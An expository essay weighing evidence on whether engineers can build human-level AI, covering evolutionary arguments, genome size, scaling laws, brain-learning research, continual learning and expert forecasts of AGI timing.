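Evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence or foresight, so Chalmers argues that engineers, who have both, can probably produce it too, and much faster.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of this argument. In one, engineers rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's insects have about 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, and assume 10<sup>25</sup> for all animals. A very simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second, so simulating all these neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP/s. Their estimates range from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. A million B200 chips perform about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

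Engineers could skip much of evolution's work. Much of it produced traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems, and mutations that always kill kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say it's unknown whether skipping such work would reduce the total by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Modern training also uses more information than natural selection, which gets little more from an animal's life than the number of its offspring. A training program uses each batch of examples to calculate a useful change to every connection. This makes it unnecessary to rerun evolution, but it doesn't show that training will find the algorithms evolution found.

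The other version of the argument is less exact. If evolution, a blind process, found a design for human intelligence, then good designs can't be extremely rare or hard to reach. This inference fails if evolution was extraordinarily lucky.

### Whether evolution was lucky

Shulman and Bostrom point out that we can't straightforwardly infer from our own existence how often human-level intelligence evolves. Whether it evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did.

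Philosophers disagree about how to reason here. In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. A woman finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the people who exist. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails, so she gives heads a probability of 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she also counts tails as 100 times more likely because it creates 100 times as many people. The two adjustments cancel, so she considers heads and tails equally likely.

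The second assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because more observers would exist if it did. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to settling a question about biology with so little biological evidence. Under the first assumption, the evidence has to come from Earth's history.

Part of that evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved among our ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So the evolution of clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems was probably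 not a fluke. But these animals' brains may use methods that don't extend to human abilities, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to conversation.

The timing is informative too. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. Earth is 4.54 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so among the planets that succeed, the share that succeed as early as Earth did is about

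(4.54 / 5.64)<sup>*n*</sup>

This probability is 22% for seven steps but only 1% for twenty, so a long series of lucky accidents is unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A single step, such as the origin of nervous systems, could still have been astronomically improbable. That step would be less of an obstacle for engineers than for evolution, because engineers already have working artificial neurons.

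### How much the genome can hold

Evolution passes on a genome, not a finished mind, so the size of the genome limits how much design a child can inherit. *The complete sequence of a human genome* gives a length of 3.055 billion base pairs without the Y chromosome, which adds about 60 million. Each base pair is one of four possibilities and so holds two bits:

3.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 775 megabytes

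*Lost in translation* compares this to an old compact disc and calls it implausible that every part of the genome matters to the brain. The figure for the brain is therefore smaller.

The human genome is too small to hold a list of the brain's connections. Zador calculates that picking out one neuron among 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses takes 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome holds. By contrast, the genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold 200 million bits, and a table showing which of its 302 neurons connect to which needs only about 91,000. Human genes must instead contain rules for growing a brain, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that these rules cover both inborn expectations about the world and the mechanisms of learning.

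The bound suggests that the inherited part of human intelligence is no larger than software that people already write, though it leaves out the living cell that reads the genome. It does not limit what an adult knows, because most of that comes from experience. The weights of a large language model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, but they correspond to what a person has learned as well as inherited. The code that trains the model is far smaller than 775 megabytes. The bound also does not make the design easy to find, since the number of possible 775-megabyte files has more than a billion digits.

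Zador thinks a small genome can supply a great deal of ability before any learning. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species digs like its biological parents. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) modelled this kind of inheritance with artificial neural networks. They gave every neuron in a network a binary label. A much smaller "genome" network took the labels of two neurons as input and produced the strength of the connection between them. The genome network had about 2,000 parameters and generated a network with 600,000, which recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any training of its own, compared with 98% for an ordinary network after full training.

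In their main test on photographs, the inherited start put the network further along the same learning curve but did not make later learning faster. A genome trained on digits was slightly worse than a random start when the task changed to recognising clothes. But a genome trained on photographs helped with reading house numbers when it was used only for the first two of the network's nine layers. It helped more than copying those two layers directly from a trained network, so compression can find rules that are useful for more than one task.

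### One algorithm or many

The physicist Michael Nielsen used genetics to estimate how complicated those rules are in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. If half of those bits affect the brain, they hold about as much information as 25 million words of English, or 30 King James Bibles. No one person could master that much information, but a community of specialists might. The estimate is rough, and it leaves out the impressive thinking abilities we share with chimpanzees.

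Nielsen's best evidence for a simple algorithm is an experiment from 2000 on newborn ferrets. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted signals from the ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a less orderly version of the orientation map found in visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to respond to lights. In people who are blind from an early age, the visual cortex takes part in reading Braille and understanding speech. Zador adds that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring. These findings suggest that much of the cortex learns in the same way and specialises according to its input.

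Marvin Minsky held the opposite view, that intelligence came from many different mechanisms. He pointed to the hundreds of brain regions with their own structures and functions. For example, one area of the human cortex responds especially to faces, and people who lose it have lasting trouble recognising them. Zador cites evidence that monkeys prefer faces the first time they see any. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas. A specialised region can therefore depend on experience as well as genes.

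Nielsen replies to Minsky that varied parts can follow from common principles, just as gravity explains the motions of both comets and planets. That is possible, but the gravity example isn't evidence that intelligence has such principles. Nielsen doubts that anyone will ever write an intelligent program in under a thousand lines, but he thinks researchers should act as if a simple algorithm exists, because optimists try more things.

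The ferret experiment also leaves out much of the brain. Byrnes divides the brain into a "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and starts life with almost no knowledge, and a "steering subsystem" in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which evolution has filled with specific drives and reactions. He estimates that the learning subsystem makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. On this view, Nielsen and Minsky could each be right about a different part of the brain.

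An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) shows how the learned and inborn parts of the brain might interact. Rats learned that when a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they shrank from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt. The rats at once approached the lever and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt while needing it. The learned part of the brain predicted salt, and an inborn system had changed the value of salt. A simple learner that stores only how good each lever has been would have had to taste the salt again while needing it before its response to the lever changed. A program can also store the prediction and the value separately, so the result doesn't rule out machine intelligence and may help in designing it.

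### Whether language models are enough

One camp holds that researchers have already found a sufficient learning algorithm. They point to how regularly language models improve. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the following formula to a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

Here *N* is the number of adjustable parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the error is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93. Ten times as much data roughly halves the last term. The formula predicts how well a model guesses text, but not which abilities appear as *N* and *D* increase. Each further gain requires a larger increase in *N* or *D* than the last.

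Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to more than 70%, without any worked solutions to copy. Yang Yue and colleagues objected that such training may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. They found that original models, given enough attempts, solved at least as many problems as the retrained ones. Even a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Researchers at Nvidia then trained for much longer, and their model solved problems on which the original had failed every time. So the limit that Yue and colleagues found seems to apply only to particular training runs.

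It is unclear how far the recipe extends. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reported in November that a Stanford study had found that scaling was hitting limits. A month earlier, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the four drivers of progress he had named in 2025 were all still working: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation while answering, and software that lets models act as agents. The two judgments may be about different things, since pretraining is the only one of Todd's drivers that consists of training on more text. The mathematical results of 2026 also came from systems that used all four.

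### What critics think is missing

Yann LeCun argues that a system trained mainly on text lacks a world model, an internal model for predicting what its actions will cause. He also used to argue that language models were bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a 1% chance of being a fatal mistake, a 500-token answer has a 0.99<sup>500</sup> chance of being sound, which is less than 1%. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Models now routinely find and fix their own errors, and a system without this ability could not have produced millions of lines of checked proof.

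The case for world models is stronger where actions are physical. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video to predict hidden parts of a scene in an abstract form. After a further 62 hours of video of robots, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen. The tasks were simple, but 62 hours is very little robot video to learn from. Language models may also build world models of a kind. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that its internal activity represented the state of the board. When they altered that representation, the network's choice of moves changed to match.

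Byrnes expects another kind of algorithm for a different reason. Language models begin by imitating what people wrote, whereas humanity invented writing, mathematics and industry with nothing to imitate. Models have found proofs that nobody had written down, which weakens this contrast, but those models had first learned mathematics from people. Nobody has tested the idea directly by training a population of models on no human knowledge and seeing what they could invent. Individual people couldn't pass that test either, since each depends on a culture built up over thousands of generations.

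Zador went further in 2019, arguing that human intelligence is so closely fitted to human needs that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it". As evidence, he said that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. They have since done so with an architecture that owes little to recent neuroscience. Machines have been slower to master his other examples, such as building a nest or loading a dishwasher, which involve skills that animals have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years.

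### How much experience learning takes

Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. A child hears perhaps 2 to 7 million words a year, so fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

Since 2023, researchers have run a contest called BabyLM to see what a model can learn from 100 million words or fewer. The winner of the first contest had a higher average score on tests of grammar and understanding than a model trained on trillions of words. Presenting the text in a childlike order, from easy to hard, mostly didn't help. In the second contest, entries that used more computation generally scored higher. A model can therefore learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, although it may have to go over them many times.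 The contest does not test whether such a model could learn chemistry or do a job.

Children also get more than words. LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has received roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the optic nerves, based on about 16,000 waking hours at about 2 megabytes a second. That is more data than the text used to train a large language model. But children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason, so most of those bytes can't be essential.

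In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on a small part of what one child saw and heard between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The data was 61 hours of video from a camera the child wore, together with what people said to the child. The network had no built-in knowledge of words or objects. When given a word and four pictures, it picked the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

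Learning speed also depends heavily on the task. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) describes mice that took about 10,000 trials over several weeks to reach 67% accuracy in a standard two-choice laboratory test. In a maze with 63 junctions, which resembles a burrow, mice found the best route after about ten rewards. Mice have the same brains in both tasks, but the maze suits what evolution prepared them to learn. Part of the gap between children and language models may have the same cause, because a model starts with almost none of that preparation and has to get it from data. If so, a fair comparison would count some of the child's evolutionary history as learning, though nobody knows how much.

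### Whether brains use backpropagation

Almost all modern networks learn by backpropagation. The program compares the network's output with the desired output, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. It then adjusts each connection to reduce the error. In 1989 Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, called this biologically unrealistic. In the brain, an error signal would have to travel backwards through connections as strong as the forward ones, but synapses carry signals one way.

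That objection has weakened. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that networks can learn even when the backward connections have fixed, random strengths, because the forward connections gradually adjust to fit them. Such substitutes have tended to do worse than backpropagation on hard problems, so they show only that brains could use something similar.

Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues looked for a teaching signal directly. They trained mice to rotate an image on a screen by controlling a few neurons in their own cortex. Activity in one group of neurons turned the image towards the target, and activity in another turned it away. Signals in the cells' outer dendrites carried information about success and error, with opposite signs in the two groups. A single reward signal broadcast to the whole brain would be the same for both groups. Backpropagation gives each neuron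 its own signal for how to change, but several other learning rules also use individual signals, and the experiment involved fewer than a dozen controlling neurons at a time.

Knowing whether brains use backpropagation would settle little about whether machines can reach human-level intelligence. If brains use a better rule, copying it might help machines learn faster. But backpropagation could still be good enough even if brains don't use it, as the results of training with it suggest.

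### Predicting brain activity

Neuroscientists have also compared trained language models with brains. They scan people reading sentences, run the same sentences through a model, and fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the model's internal activity. Then they test the formula on new sentences. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models this way. On one set of brain scans, the best model predicted nearly all the variation that wasn't noise, and models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better.

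Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024) later found a flaw in some of this work. Brain activity changes slowly, so if researchers test predictions on moments close to those used for fitting, a feature that encodes only closeness in time can predict the activity better than a language model. When they split the data more strictly, simple properties such as sentence length, position and the meanings of single words explained most of what the language models had predicted.

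Some of the match between language models and the brain holds up under stricter tests. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to choose sentences that should strongly excite or quieten the brain's language areas, and the sentences did so in new volunteers. Carvalho and Lampinen note that researchers still disagree about what such resemblances explain. A model and a brain that both learn English will come to represent some of the same regularities, however they learn them. The comparisons are therefore better evidence about the algorithms the brain has learned than about the ones it uses to learn, and they provide little evidence about thinking that happens outside the language areas.

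### Learning after deployment

People keep learning all their lives, but most language models stop changing when their developers release them. A model can still use new information that is in the conversation or in stored notes, which is enough for many jobs. But a new employee gains skills over months that she could not get by rereading her notes.

The main difficulty is that training a network on something new tends to erase what it knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on old questions. Ordinary training cut its score by 89%, while changing only the few memory slots that the new facts used most cut it by 11%. Networks can also gradually stop learning. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in 2024 that standard networks, trained on one task after another, ended up learning no better than a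 much simpler network. Regularly resetting a few little-used units prevented this.

Other researchers let the model direct its own learning. In a 2025 system from MIT called SEAL, a model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them. The researchers then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. A model trained on the passage alone got 33.5% right. Adding its own notes raised this to 39.7%, and rewarding it for useful notes raised it to 47%. The model still forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described a method in which a model is given an example of a task and teaches a copy of itself that doesn't have the example. Their model learned several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones.

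In these experiments, fairly small changes to standard methods reduced the known problems with continual learning. This is evidence against the idea that continual learning needs something no digital network can have. But the experiments covered only a handful of skills, and they don't show whether the same changes would work over the years of a career.

### What experts expect

Surveys of experts cover whether human-level AI will ever arrive, when it will, and whether present methods will produce it. The most quoted survey on present methods is from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The Decoder reported that 67% of the respondents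 worked in academia. They answered before the mathematical results of 2026, so the figure shows only what they thought before then. Researchers who doubted that scaling would be enough could still expect human-level AI to arrive by other methods.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a commercial system to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

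The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because the experts' dates assume that it happens, someone who held all the median expert's views would put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and by 2065 at 60%. The 20% left over from the 80% estimate includes arrival after 2100, systems that cost too much, and panels that can't agree, so it is not simply the chance of "never".

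Small changes in wording can move such dates by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The 50% date for machines that could fully automate every occupation, which sounds almost the same, was 2116.

Forecasters also change their minds quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracked a group of public forecasters and found that nearly all who revised their dates in 2025 made them later, while all who revised them between January and April 2026 made them earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, but a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Todd found that over 18 months superforecasters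 and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. These underestimates are a reason to suspect that the 2050 date is too late, but other forecasts have been too early. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.
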